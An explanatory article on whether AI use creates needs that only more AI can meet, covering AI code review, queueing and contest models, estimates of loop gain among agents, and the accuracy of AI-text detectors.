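# AI systems creating needs that only further AI systems can meet

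## What is a need that only AI can meet?

Some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) create work that people then give to more AI. Programmers who write code with AI have more code to check, and some of them check it with AI. Attackers who automate their break-ins push their targets towards automated defences. Economists noticed long ago that inventions create openings for other inventions, as cars did for petrol stations. The stronger claim about AI is that its use creates needs that only further AI can meet, so that each round of AI use leads to another, with people playing a smaller part each time.

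Code review at software companies is a clear example. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, can write a change to a program in minutes. Another programmer customarily reads each proposed change, or pull request, before it goes into the product. In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that many pull requests were being skimmed when they needed a close reading. Anthropic therefore built a reviewer out of AI agents, which search a pull request for bugs in parallel, filter out false alarms and post a ranked list of the remaining bugs. With the AI reviewer, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

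Anthropic sells both the agent that writes the code and the agents that review it, so its account of the bottleneck also promotes its own products. But other companies had seen the same opportunity. GitHub made an AI reviewer generally available in April 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds code review to Claude Code for enterprises*, and CodeRabbit offers unlimited reviews at a flat rate. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, who merged considerably more pull requests as their teams adopted AI.

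AI code review also creates more work. On pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, 84% of Anthropic's reviews find at least one issue, and the average is 7.5 issues. Someone has to fix them, and if an engineer hands them back to the coding agent, it writes new code that also needs a review.

### Opportunity niches

The economist W. Brian Arthur uses the term "opportunity niche" for a need that a technology could usefully fill. Earlier technologies often create these needs, a process Arthur describes most fully in the 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*.

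Arthur (2013), in *Complexity economics*, breaks the process into six steps and illustrates them with the railway locomotive:

1. A new technology appears. Around 1829 engineers put the locomotive together from steam engines, boilers, cranks and iron wheels that already existed.
2. It replaces older technologies, in this case horse-drawn trains.
3. It opens niches. Someone has to make iron rails, and someone has to organise a railway.
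4. The technologies it displaces fade, and their needs fade with them. Canals and horse haulage withered, and so did the trades that had served them.
5. It becomes a component of larger things, such as a system for moving goods across a country.
6. Costs and prices readjust, which changes the rewards for the next invention.

Each of these events can set off others, so the sequence has no natural end. Arthur also writes that most of the demand for technologies "comes from the needs of technologies themselves." Once people had cars, for example, they needed oil exploration, refining, petrol distribution and repair shops, none of which anyone would have wanted on that scale for its own sake.

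Arthur's book adds that new technologies bring problems that open niches for further technologies, and these in turn bring more problems. A passage quoted on Goodreads' *The Nature of Technology Quotes* gives the example of textile machinery. The machines made the factory system possible, the factories needed labour and housing, and the solutions to those needs created more needs. After a century or so, the result was Victorian industry.

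The AI reviewer fits this scheme in that coding agents create a need for it, as locomotives created a need for rails. But Arthur uses "technology" for any means to a human purpose, explicitly including organisations, laws and institutions. In Arthur's account, the needs created by the excesses of the mills were met by child-safety laws, rules on working conditions and trade unions, not by more machines. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect that heavy use of AI will create needs, but no particular reason to expect that AI will meet them.

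A niche does not guarantee that anything will fill it, either. In 2005 Arthur and a colleague, Wolfgang Polak, built a computer simulation of how technologies evolve, which Arthur describes in *An Experiment in Evolution*. It started with one primitive logic circuit and a long list of wanted functions, such as adding two numbers. At each step it wired existing circuits together at random and kept as a building block any combination that matched something on the list. After about 250,000 steps, several runs had produced an 8-bit adder, the core of a simple calculator, which blind search would have had practically no chance of finding. Some complex needs still went unmet. When a better circuit replaced an older one, the parts that had served only the older one also lost their use, sometimes setting off a chain of further losses.

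The experiment supports claims about AI loops less than it seems to, because Arthur and Polak fixed the list of needs in advance. They tested how combinations come to fill niches, but not whether filling a niche creates new ones, which is the question here. Dan Gordon made a broader complaint in *An -ology of technology* (2010), his review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology. He wrote that hardly anyone doubted that technologies arise from other technologies, and that it is hard to say what the theory predicts. That seems fair, since Arthur's account would have predicted some response to a flood of machine-written code, but not its size or form.

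### Loops, and two kinds of need

A loop is a sequence in which people's use of AI creates a need, someone uses AI to meet it, and that use creates another need. If a team buys an AI reviewer and then fixes the bugs by hand, it has met a need that AI created, but the sequence stops there. How far a loop runs depends on its loop gain, the average number of further units of AI work that one unit triggers.

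AI created a need, rather than merely serving it, if the need would disappear without the earlier use of AI. If Anthropic's engineers went back to typing their own code, they would produce less of it, and the extra reviewing would no longer be needed. AI created only that extra need, since programmers reviewed each other's code long before they had agents and would still do so.

The needs that AI use creates are mostly of two kinds. A checking need is the need to examine AI output before anyone relies on it, and code review is the standard example. A contest need is the need to match an opponent who has begun to use AI, as when a bank faces automated attacks. The two kinds differ in who controls how much work arrives. A team that checks its own agent's code can tell the agent to write less or to make smaller changes that are easier to read. The bank has no such control over its attackers,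 who will look for ways round any defence it puts up.

Checking needs are therefore likely to be easier to contain, though the distinction is not always clear. A software team whose competitors ship three times as much code may not feel free to tell its agent to write less, and a teacher reading an essay is no longer only checking it once the student starts to disguise machine-written text.

### Four meanings of "only"

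Someone who says that only AI can meet a need may mean any of four things. From the strongest to the weakest:

- Ability: no person could do the task, however long they had.
- Speed: a person could do it, but not before the moment for acting had passed.
- Volume: a person could do any single item in time, but there are too many items for the people available.
- Cost: enough people could do all of it, and AI does it for less.

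Hiring more people can solve a problem of volume but not one of speed. Ten reviewers can read ten times as much as one, but ten guards who each need a minute to decide still need a minute. Volume problems are often partly cost problems, since higher pay would usually attract more people. But money can't fix every shortage, because no wage will produce several thousand trained security engineers by next month.

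All four grades compare AI with people, but showing that people can't meet a need doesn't show that only AI can. No person can search a million files for an exact phrase in a few seconds, but an ordinary search program can do it without AI. A rule might also resolve the need, as might doing less of whatever caused it.

Anthropic's announcement of its code review tool sometimes suggests that human reviewers lack the ability to do the job, since it credits the tool with finding bugs they often miss. Its main example, however, is a matter of volume. A one-line change would have broken authentication, the check on who is logging in, for a live service, and the engineer admitted afterwards that they would not have caught it. But Anthropic also describes the fault as easy to read past and obvious once pointed out, so the engineer was short of attention rather than ability.

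Cost also matters. An AI review averages $15–25. If we assume for illustration that an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, that buys nine to fifteen minutes, which is too short to read a thousand-line change carefully. But many people can read a ten-line change in five minutes, so the AI reviewer has no obvious price advantage on small changes unless its lighter pass on them costs much less than the average.

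Spam filtering is an older loop and a better test, because it has had decades to run. It began without AI, when senders could mail millions of people for almost nothing. Mail providers responded with statistical filters, which learn the features of junk mail from messages people have already sorted. Spammers then misspelled words and hid text inside pictures to get past the filters, which gave providers a reason to build better ones. The need for better filters has been a contest need in the full sense since the first filters appeared.

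Most people can recognise junk mail at a glance, and spam filters learned from their judgments, so sorting it does not take an ability that only AI has. AI is rarely needed for speed either, since an e-mail can usually wait a few minutes. It is needed because of the volume. Suppose a provider receives a billion messages a day and a person needs three seconds to read each one. The reading would take about 833,000 hours every day, or some 104,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and it would expose private mail to strangers. Providers also keep lists of servers that send junk and check whether a sender's address is genuine, and neither measure requires AI. Only AI, however, can handle the mail that these simpler measures leave unsorted at that volume.

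A traveller in Seoul uses a translation app to read a menu in Portuguese. A human translator could do this, but none is at the table, and hiring one would cost more than the dinner. On speed and cost, the case that only AI can meet this need is at least as good as it is for code review. But there is no loop, because the traveller would still be hungry and unable to read Korean if nobody had used AI before. How badly people need AI for a task is a separate question from whether AI created the task. The same app can still start a loop elsewhere. A hospital that gives patients machine-translated instructions for their medicines now has translations to check.

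### The claim in four steps

With these terms in place, the full claim comes apart into four statements:

1. The use of AI creates a new need.
2. Only AI can meet that need.
3. Meeting it with AI excludes people, who lose working time, decisions, understanding or the power to stop the process.
4. The growth in AI that results does not depend on human demand, meaning what people want and will pay for or order, as consumers, owners, employees or governments.

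People often assert these in one breath, as if each carried the next along with it. None does.

AI use can create needs that people meet. A new data centre needs electricians, and a company that lets agents act on its behalf needs lawyers to settle who is liable for the agents' mistakes. A team with more pull requests than it can review can limit how many each engineer may open in a week, which is a small-scale version of the laws Arthur had in mind.

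Even if only AI can read every code change, people don't necessarily lose their role. Anthropic's AI reviewer cannot approve a pull request, so a person still does that. That person may know more about what is being released than when everyone skimmed the changes, or less if approving comes to mean glancing at the AI's summary. In the second case, the engineer still makes the decision but with less understanding, and a single measure of "exclusion" would miss that loss.

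The exclusion of humans can be nearly complete even when human demand drives all of the work. Hardly anyone sorts spam by hand now, and email providers run filters because their users want a usable inbox. A firm that replaces its code reviewers with AI agents excludes those reviewers because its owners want to save money.

Arthur argues in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* that technology builds itself through human inventors and developers, much as a coral reef builds itself through small organisms. It can be called self-producing "providing we bracket human activity and take it as given". Arthur's statement that technology "creates itself out of itself" does not show that technology could grow without human demand, because it sets human activity aside only to describe the process. Cars created demand for petrol pumps, for example, but the demand for cars came from people who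 wanted to drive.

Kevin Kelly's *Opportunities Before Efficiencies* (KK, 1998) describes a loop in which technology creates demand and then supplies what meets it. Every step in Kelly's examples involves something people want. People who can fly want to watch television while flying, and then want to choose the programme. There is a separate dispute about whether wants created by production itself should count as human demand.

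Dix (2012), in *books*, a review of Arthur alongside the historian George Basalla, objects that Arthur underplays the people who do the selecting. Consumers choose among products and governments regulate them, so humanity is more like a farmer choosing which stock to breed than someone facing a wild animal. Gordon, in a review in Issues in Science and Technology, is more concerned about who does the choosing, pointing to economic interests and politics, and expects anti-ageing creams to develop faster than cheap mosquito nets. On that view, a loop could run entirely on the demand of a few owners while most of the people it affects don't want it, and the fourth statement would still be false.

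## Why would AI work create more AI work, and when does the process stop?

Three standard models give a partial estimate of how far a loop runs: a queueing model for checking needs, a contest model for contest needs, and a branching process for the loop gain. Their application to AI loops here is illustrative, and the round numbers below are invented unless attributed to a named study.

### When checking falls behind

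Take a team that reviews code changes. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of changes that arrive in a day, and μ (mu) the average number the team could review in a day if it were never idle. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random moments, review times vary at random, and the team takes one change at a time in order of arrival. The average change then spends

1/(μ − λ) days

in the system, counting both the wait and the review itself. The formula holds only while λ is below μ. For a team that can review 10 changes a day, it gives these delays:

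| Changes arriving per day | Average time until the review is done |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.84 | 6.25 days |
| 10 or more | no limit, because the queue never clears |

Going from 8 changes a day to 9.84, a 23% increase, makes the delay more than twelve times as long. With almost no slack, the team takes days to clear a backlog that it would otherwise clear soon after a busy morning. At 12 changes a day, the team falls two further behind every day, so about 200 are waiting after 100 working days. If reviewing time rose in step with code output, a tripling like Anthropic's would overload any team that had been busy more than a third of the time.

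Suppose 12 changes a day now arrive and the team wants its half-day turnaround back. It needs a gap of two between μ and λ, and it has four ways to get one:

- Check less. If reviewers spend 29% less time on each change, they can handle 14 a day.
- Submit less. The team caps submissions at 8 a day.
- Add people. It needs about 40% more reviewing capacity.
- Add AI. Software takes over enough of the reviewing to cut the human time per change by 29%.

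Only the last of these continues the loop. Checking less is probably the default, since it needs no budget and nobody has to announce it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that it can also be rational. In their model, a reviewer skips any AI draft whose chance of containing an error is below θ/(κK), where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue, K is the loss if an error gets through, and κ measures how quickly reviewing finds errors. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts go through unread. In one of their numerical examples, an increase in risky drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers start passing drafts with a one-in-four chance of error.

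When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours per application. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research finding that they then search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less often valid. It adds that training, tools and hiring raise reviewing capacity, but more slowly than AI-assisted output can grow. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) similarly defines "verification pressure" as the rate of incoming scientific claims times the cost of checking one, divided by the capacity for checking. Above 1, reviewers can check only some of the claims. The model assumes this selectivity, but the evidence from patent offices, though not about AI, makes the assumption reasonable.

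Adding AI doesn't necessarily clear the queue either. Bartolucci and Vivo count all the human time an AI-assisted task takes: the time spent checking the draft, plus the chance that an error escapes multiplied by the time needed to repair the damage. AI relieves the queue only if this total is less than the time the task takes by hand. In their main example, a task takes one hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour of checking plus a 15% chance of repairs that average about 2.3 hours, for a total of 0.85 hours.

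Suppose that team has ten hours of attention a day. If 11 tasks arrive each day, it can't keep up by hand and has to send at least 61% of them through the AI route to get the queue under control. If 12 arrive, it falls behind even with all of them on the AI route, because the work takes 10.2 hours. A tool that saves 15% of people's time can absorb a small rise in volume but not a tripling. To handle 30 tasks a day, people would have to spend less than 20 minutes on each, including repairs.

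When the team isn't busy, the same tool makes the queue slower. Most tasks go through quickly, but the occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. In the example, average waits are longer with AI than without it whenever the workload would take up less than about 76% of the manual team's capacity. The case for an AI reviewer therefore depends heavily on the workload, which earlier AI use may have created.

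The simple queue model assumes a fixed arrival rate, but engineers who see a week-long queue may write less or bundle several changes into one. Urgent changes jump ahead. A team may also have plenty of reviewers but only two who understand the payment system, so for payment changes μ is the rate at which those two can review. All of this affects actual delays, such as those studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) at a company committed to doubling its merged pull requests per engineer.

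Reviewed work can also return to the queue. If one review in five sends a change back for another review, eight new changes a day require ten reviews. A team that can do ten reviews a day then has no spare time, although it would seem to have 20% free if only new changes were counted.

### When an opponent uses AI too

A reviewer can tell when a change has been checked enough, but in a contest, how much work is enough depends on what the other side does. The usual model of such contests comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who devised it for people competing for political favours.

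Say a bank and a gang of thieves are fighting over an account worth V. The bank puts in x units of effort and the thieves put in y, and the bank keeps the money with probability x/(x + y). Each unit of effort costs c. The bank's expected payoff is

V·x/(x + y) − c·x

and the thieves' payoff has the same form with x and y swapped. One more unit of effort raises the bank's expected winnings by V·y/(x + y)², so the bank should keep adding effort until that gain has fallen to c. If both sides face the same cost they make the same choice, and y equals x. The condition then becomes V/(4x) = c, which gives

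x = V/(4c)

With $1 million at stake and a cost of $100 per unit, each side buys 2,500 units, spends $250,000 and wins half the time. If AI cuts the cost to $10 a unit for both, each side buys 25,000 units, still spends $250,000 and still wins half the time. The number of automated attacks and defences would rise tenfold, and neither side would be better off.

The result is very different if only one side gets the cheaper technology. If the bank pays c₁ per unit of effort and the thieves pay c₂, the bank stops adding effort when V·y/(x + y)² = c₁, and the thieves stop when V·x/(x + y)² = c₂. Dividing the first condition by the second gives y/x = c₁/c₂, so the bank wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). If the bank still relies on human work at $100 a unit and the thieves use AI at $1, the bank's probability of winning is 1/101, or about 1%.

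Once the thieves adopt AI, the bank can face strong pressure to do the same. Before either side used AI, the contest was worth $250,000 to the bank after its costs. When only the thieves have AI, it is worth about $98. If the bank then adopts AI on the same terms, the value returns to $250,000. If switching has any fixed cost, both sides end up slightly worse off than if neither had switched.

This is about the best theoretical case for saying that only AI can meet a need, and "only" here means that the alternatives cost too much. The case also assumes that the bank has no cheap alternative. If a hardware key or a one-day delay on large transfers stops most thefts, the bank can defend itself cheaply without AI, and the 1% no longer applies.

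The value each side puts on winning also affects the odds. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of this literature, gives a general formula in which the odds depend on each side's cost divided by that value. A hospital that values its records a hundred times as much as a thief does could offset a hundredfold cost disadvantage, but it would spend a hundred times as much as the thief.

The prize limits total spending. Two equal sides competing for a prize worth V together spend half of V. Two unequal sides spend less, because the weaker one has little to gain by trying hard and the stronger one doesn't need to. In the 100-to-1 case, each spends just under $10,000 competing for a prize of $1 million. With n equal contestants, Corchón's formula gives a total of (n − 1)V/n, which stays below V and approaches it as n grows. A contestant who expected to spend more than the prize was worth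 would do better to drop out.

That limits the money spent but not the amount of AI work, because V/(4c) keeps rising as c falls. The prize can also grow, for instance if companies let agents handle more of their payments.

People in laboratory experiments regularly spend more than the model predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) reports a median excess of 72% across the experiments it reviews. At that rate, two equal contestants would together spend 86% of the prize. *Over-dissipation and convergence in rent-seeking experiments* (2012) reports that total spending exceeds the prize in some experiments. The bound therefore applies to sensible spending, and a frightened security department may exceed it.

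A more basic worry is that Tullock's formula makes some kind of race unavoidable. If neither side makes any effort, the first to make a tiny effort wins everything, so peace can never last. The economist Jack Hirshleifer objected that peace and surrender do sometimes happen. His 1989 paper, *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a formula in which the odds depend on the difference between the two efforts rather than their ratio, as in Tullock's. A side that makes no effort then keeps some chance of winning. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, both sides value the prize at 100 and neither finds it worthwhile to spend anything. In another, one side values it at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second gives up but keeps a 6.7% chance of winning.

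Tullock's formula has respectable theoretical support. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya classify derivations of contest formulas into four types and find that all four can produce it. But Hirshleifer thought that formulas based on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, like Tullock's, suit battles on open ground with full information, while formulas based on the difference suit conflicts with refuges and poor information. Computer security looks more like the second kind of conflict, since attackers rarely know everything about a target and a target can take some systems offline. If so, the Tullock model probably overstates how surely one side's AI forces the other to respond.

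It may also understate the response because it leaves out the effort that attackers put into beating a particular defence. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) adds this effort to a Tullock-type model of AI in cybersecurity, in which the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and wears down the defender's AI. Defensive spending can then give the attacker more reason to invest, since there is more defence to wear down.

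The race in Bono's model settles at a steady level from any starting point if it has only one equilibrium. One sufficient condition for this is that attackers' AI gets stronger at a diminishing rate and doesn't wear defences down too fast. Defences that lose a fixed fraction of their remaining strength with each extra unit of attack don't meet this condition, and they can produce several possible outcomes. When defences wear down quickly but still meet the condition, both sides keep investing heavily at the steady level.

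### Loop gain

Neither model shows whether AI work would continue if people stopped asking for it. For that we need the loop gain, k.

Suppose a human request starts one unit of AI work. That unit triggers k more on average, each of those triggers k more, and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. A gain of 0.5 turns one request into two units of work, 0.9 turns it into ten, and 0.99 into a hundred.

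At k = 0.9, earlier AI work triggers nine of every ten units of work, but all of the activity still depends on human requests. If the requests stopped, each round of work would be a tenth smaller than the one before. After 44 rounds less than 1% of the original activity would be left, and soon there would be none. Someone who saw in the logs that 90% of the activity was AI responding to AI would therefore be wrong to conclude that people no longer had much to do with it.

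The process sustains itself only when k is 1 or more. At exactly 1, each unit replaces itself on average, although chance will eventually end any single chain. Above 1, a chain that survives its first few rounds grows. If k is 1.1, activity after 100 rounds is on average nearly 14,000 times its starting level. This growth stops when the money or computing power runs out, or when someone notices, as happened after two booksellers' pricing programs had pushed a book's price into the millions of dollars.

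The main simplification here is treating the gain k as a constant. If a company has a monthly AI budget, its gain drops to zero once the budget is spent. Gains also differ between the steps of a chain, so a first step may trigger a lot of work that leads to no further work.

The gain also depends on the unit used to count work. Suppose an agent wrote a new thousand-line pull request each time Anthropic's AI reviewer found an issue in an old one, which happens with 84% of pull requests that long. Each round of writing and reviewing would then have a gain of 0.84, and one original pull request would lead to a total of 6.25, including itself. But the fix for seven bugs is usually much shorter than the thousand lines that contained them, and a short change is less likely to need fixing. The gain would be much lower if work were counted in lines of code or in dollars. An estimate of k should therefore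 use a unit that reflects the size of the work, such as the amount of computing it uses.

### Measuring k

The best data would record what triggered each piece of AI work. Code-hosting sites come close, since they log who wrote each change, who commented on it and what the author did next. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises several studies of such logs. Many AI-written pull requests get no review, and automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing of the rest. In 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. At Google, developers used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments. If people handled the rest by hand, the gain through that step was at most 0.075 per comment. Today's agents probably handle a much larger share, which researchers could measure from the same logs.

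On the accounting tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 started an average of 4.9 subagents (helper agents that take on part of the job) per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 started between 0.2 and 0.4. The models that delegated most didn't gain the most from the software set-up being tested, and *APEX-Accounting* attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences. This suggests that developers can change k considerably by changing how a model works.

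Even if a task uses 4.9 subagents, k may be lower than 4.9, because the subagents may start none of their own. Designers can also end the chain by limiting its depth. *AgentSpawn* (2026), a proposed system for writing code with many agents, would allow three levels: a parent, its children and its grandchildren. Even if every agent above the bottom level started 4.9 others, one task would use only about 30 agents in total.

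Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, is a reasonable place to look for self-sustaining AI activity because only AI agents post there. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, examined its first three and a half days, which produced 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Agents commented on posts quickly, with a median of 24 seconds before the first comment, but rarely replied to each other's comments. The average post got 7.70 direct replies, and the average comment got 0.07. In a larger collection of 3.5 million comments, *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that 5.0% were replies to other comments.

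The gain within a thread is therefore between 0.05 and 0.07. Each post gets 7.70 direct replies on average, but those replies attract so few of their own that they make almost no difference to whether the conversation continues.

A comment may also prompt an agent to write a new post, and the reply data would not link the two. Each post in Holtz's data has about 8.3 comments below it. If one comment in every 8.3 prompted a new post somewhere on the site, each post would lead to one new post on average, and the gain for the whole cycle would be 1. To rule that out, a researcher would need to know what each agent had read before it posted and whether its owner had told it to post.

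When logs don't record what caused each event, researchers can try to infer causes from timing. Finance researchers do this with Hawkes processes, models in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. The average number of events that one event directly triggers is called the branching ratio, and it plays the same role as k. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) explains that this ratio also equals the share of all events that earlier events triggered, so a gain of 0.9 means that earlier events triggered 90% of all events.

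Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated this ratio for price changes in a heavily traded US stock-index future. It was around 0.3 from 1998 to 2000 and 0.7 to 0.8 after early 2007, by which time computers were doing much of the trading. This is probably the closest precedent for estimating k. At first sight, the increase suggests that automation strengthened the loop.

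Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, disagreed. They reproduced the rise when they counted events in a fixed 30-second window, but when they halved the window every 18 months to keep pace with the speed of trading, the ratio stayed roughly constant. On their reading, reactions had become faster but not more numerous. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI agents. If agents respond in seconds where people took hours, a one-minute window will include reactions that it used to miss, and k will seem to have risen.

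Changes in human demand can also mislead. According to *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026), if outside events become more frequent and the model doesn't allow for it, the estimated ratio will be too high, sometimes high enough to make the process look self-sustaining. Timing helps tell the two apart, because triggered events follow their causes at characteristic delays and outside events do not. For AI, the obvious precaution is to log human requests alongside the agents' activity. Otherwise a company that had gained a lot of customers could look like one whose agents were creating work for each other.

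## Does AI-written text need AI to detect and read it?

Essays, cover letters and reviews of scientific papers usually come with no record of whether a person or an AI wrote them, unlike changes on a code-hosting site. A reader who wants to know has to judge from the text alone.

Detecting AI text and reading it are different needs. A teacher wants to know whether the student wrote the essay. An employer with 800 applications for one job may not mind who wrote them but still has to get through them, and AI lets applicants produce long, fluent ones with almost no effort.

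### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model, the kind of AI that writes text, gives every possible next word a probability. A detector can run a suspect passage through such a model and record the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each of the N words in it. The passage's perplexity is then

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is 10 if the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, and 50 if it gave every word a one-in-fifty chance. AI text tends to score low because language models mostly choose likely words. Detectors may also measure burstiness, or how much the predictability varies within the passage. GPTZero relies on both measures, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026. A weakness of this approach is that people also write predictably, especially in contracts and lab reports.

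Other detectors, such as Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers that learn which features separate human from AI writing by training on large collections of both. Pangram's developers also train it further on human texts that resemble AI writing, to reduce false accusations.

A watermark works differently, because the developer of the language model plants it in advance. In a well-known scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step. The model slightly favours green words, which anyone with the key can count. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of ordinary writing should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance less than once in 100 million passages.

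Detecting watermarked text doesn't require AI, because a program can simply count the green words. But watermarks depend on the developer's cooperation, and people can download models that don't add them. For text without a watermark, the detector is an AI system or uses one to calculate its scores.

### How often detectors are wrong

Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is human writing that the detector flags as AI, and a false negative is AI writing that it misses.

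On unedited text, the best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing or miss AI writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and AI counterparts from four language models. Pangram flagged at most 0.8% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI passages from any model in any genre. GPTZero's highest error rates were 2.4% and 7%. An older open-source detector flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre, which makes it useless as evidence that someone used AI.

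Those are best-case figures, since Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to suit the texts they were testing. Epoch AI left the detectors at their default settings and used newer language models. It also had the models imitate particular authors:

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Ordinary AI text missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
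| AI imitations of an author missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI imitations of scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's nineteen false positives were fiction, where it flagged about one human passage in ten. The other two detectors did well, flagging none of the 495 human passages, but their true false-positive rates could still be about 0.6%. At that rate, a university would wrongly flag 60 of every 10,000 honest essays. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts. This is consistent with Epoch AI's results, but the test is too small to settle the question.

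The detectors agree less often on published writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero classed 108 of the articles labelled AI as human, and 10 of those labelled human as at least partly AI. One detector must have been at least partly wrong about each of those 118 articles.

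AI-written text is much harder to detect after it has been rewritten to evade detectors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model write or revise abstracts for 642 published papers and then put the results through a commercial tool sold for evading detectors. Before that step, Pangram missed about 3% of the abstracts the model had written from scratch, and GPTZero missed about 15%. Afterwards, both missed at least 96% of all the abstracts the model had written or revised.

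Yet a year earlier, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram held up well against a different rewriting tool. Both results are probably right, and a detector's advantage probably lasts only until the next version of some rewriting tool. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race. The need for better detectors is therefore a contest need, like the need for better spam filters.

Karr and colleagues also tested human-written abstracts that AI had only polished. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. A student who wrote an essay and had AI polish it would thus be more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write the whole essay and then used the paid rewriting tool. The gap may be smaller for lighter editing, because the polishing instructions asked for better, more natural prose, not just grammar corrections.

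Among recent abstracts that the researchers had not altered, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. AI use probably explains much of the difference, unless theologians' style has changed a great deal, because neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any unaltered abstract from 2013–15, including 152 in theology and political science. Karr and colleagues also connect high scores with long and academic words, which suggests that the detector may be flagging a style of writing.

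### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The reliability of a flag depends on how many students used AI:

| Share of essays written by AI | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
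|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, the detector flags 95 of those and 99 of the human-written ones, so about half of the accused students are innocent. At a university where AI wrote half the essays, the same detector's accusations are nearly always right. Its accusations are therefore least reliable where cheating is rare, which is also where they are likely to do the most damage to a student's reputation.

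AI use is no longer rare at some institutions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. In 2025, 56% of applicants sent at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written with high confidence, although all had signed a statement that they had not used AI. False positives can explain very little of that 56%. Each applicant wrote five essays, so a 1% error rate per essay could have flagged nearly 5% of honest applicants, but GPTZero flagged virtually nobody in the three admissions cycles before applicants had ChatGPT.

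### People as detectors

Most people are very poor at detecting AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants were 50–52% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. It also cites other research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

People who often write with AI are far better at detecting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid five such people to judge 300 articles, half of them written by AI. Their majority verdict was wrong about one article. The best detector in the comparison, a version of Pangram built to resist rewriting tools, caught the same share of AI articles but wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones. The five looked for words that AI overuses, formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings, and they could explain their verdicts.

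The sample was only five people, and they were not equally reliable. One of them caught almost every article by the older models but only 17% of those by the newest, and none once a tool had rewritten them. A school that relied on one confident member of staff could easily have picked that person. Confidence does not indicate skill, because readers who rarely used AI were also confident but did about as well as chance.

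Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 an article, so a panel of five would cost $10 an essay, or $100,000 for 10,000 essays. At the $15–30 an hour they report, each judgment took four to eight minutes, so 10,000 essays would take 3,300 to 6,700 hours of reading. People can detect AI text, but AI can clearly check more of it for less money. A panel is affordable for one disputed essay, and a teacher can avoid the problem with a supervised exam.

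University admissions staff are somewhere in between. Isley and colleagues asked five of them to judge up to 100 essays each. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have rated the AI one as more suspicious about 70% of the time. The researchers used GPTZero to determine which essays were AI-written, so this figure measures how closely the staff agreed with the detector.

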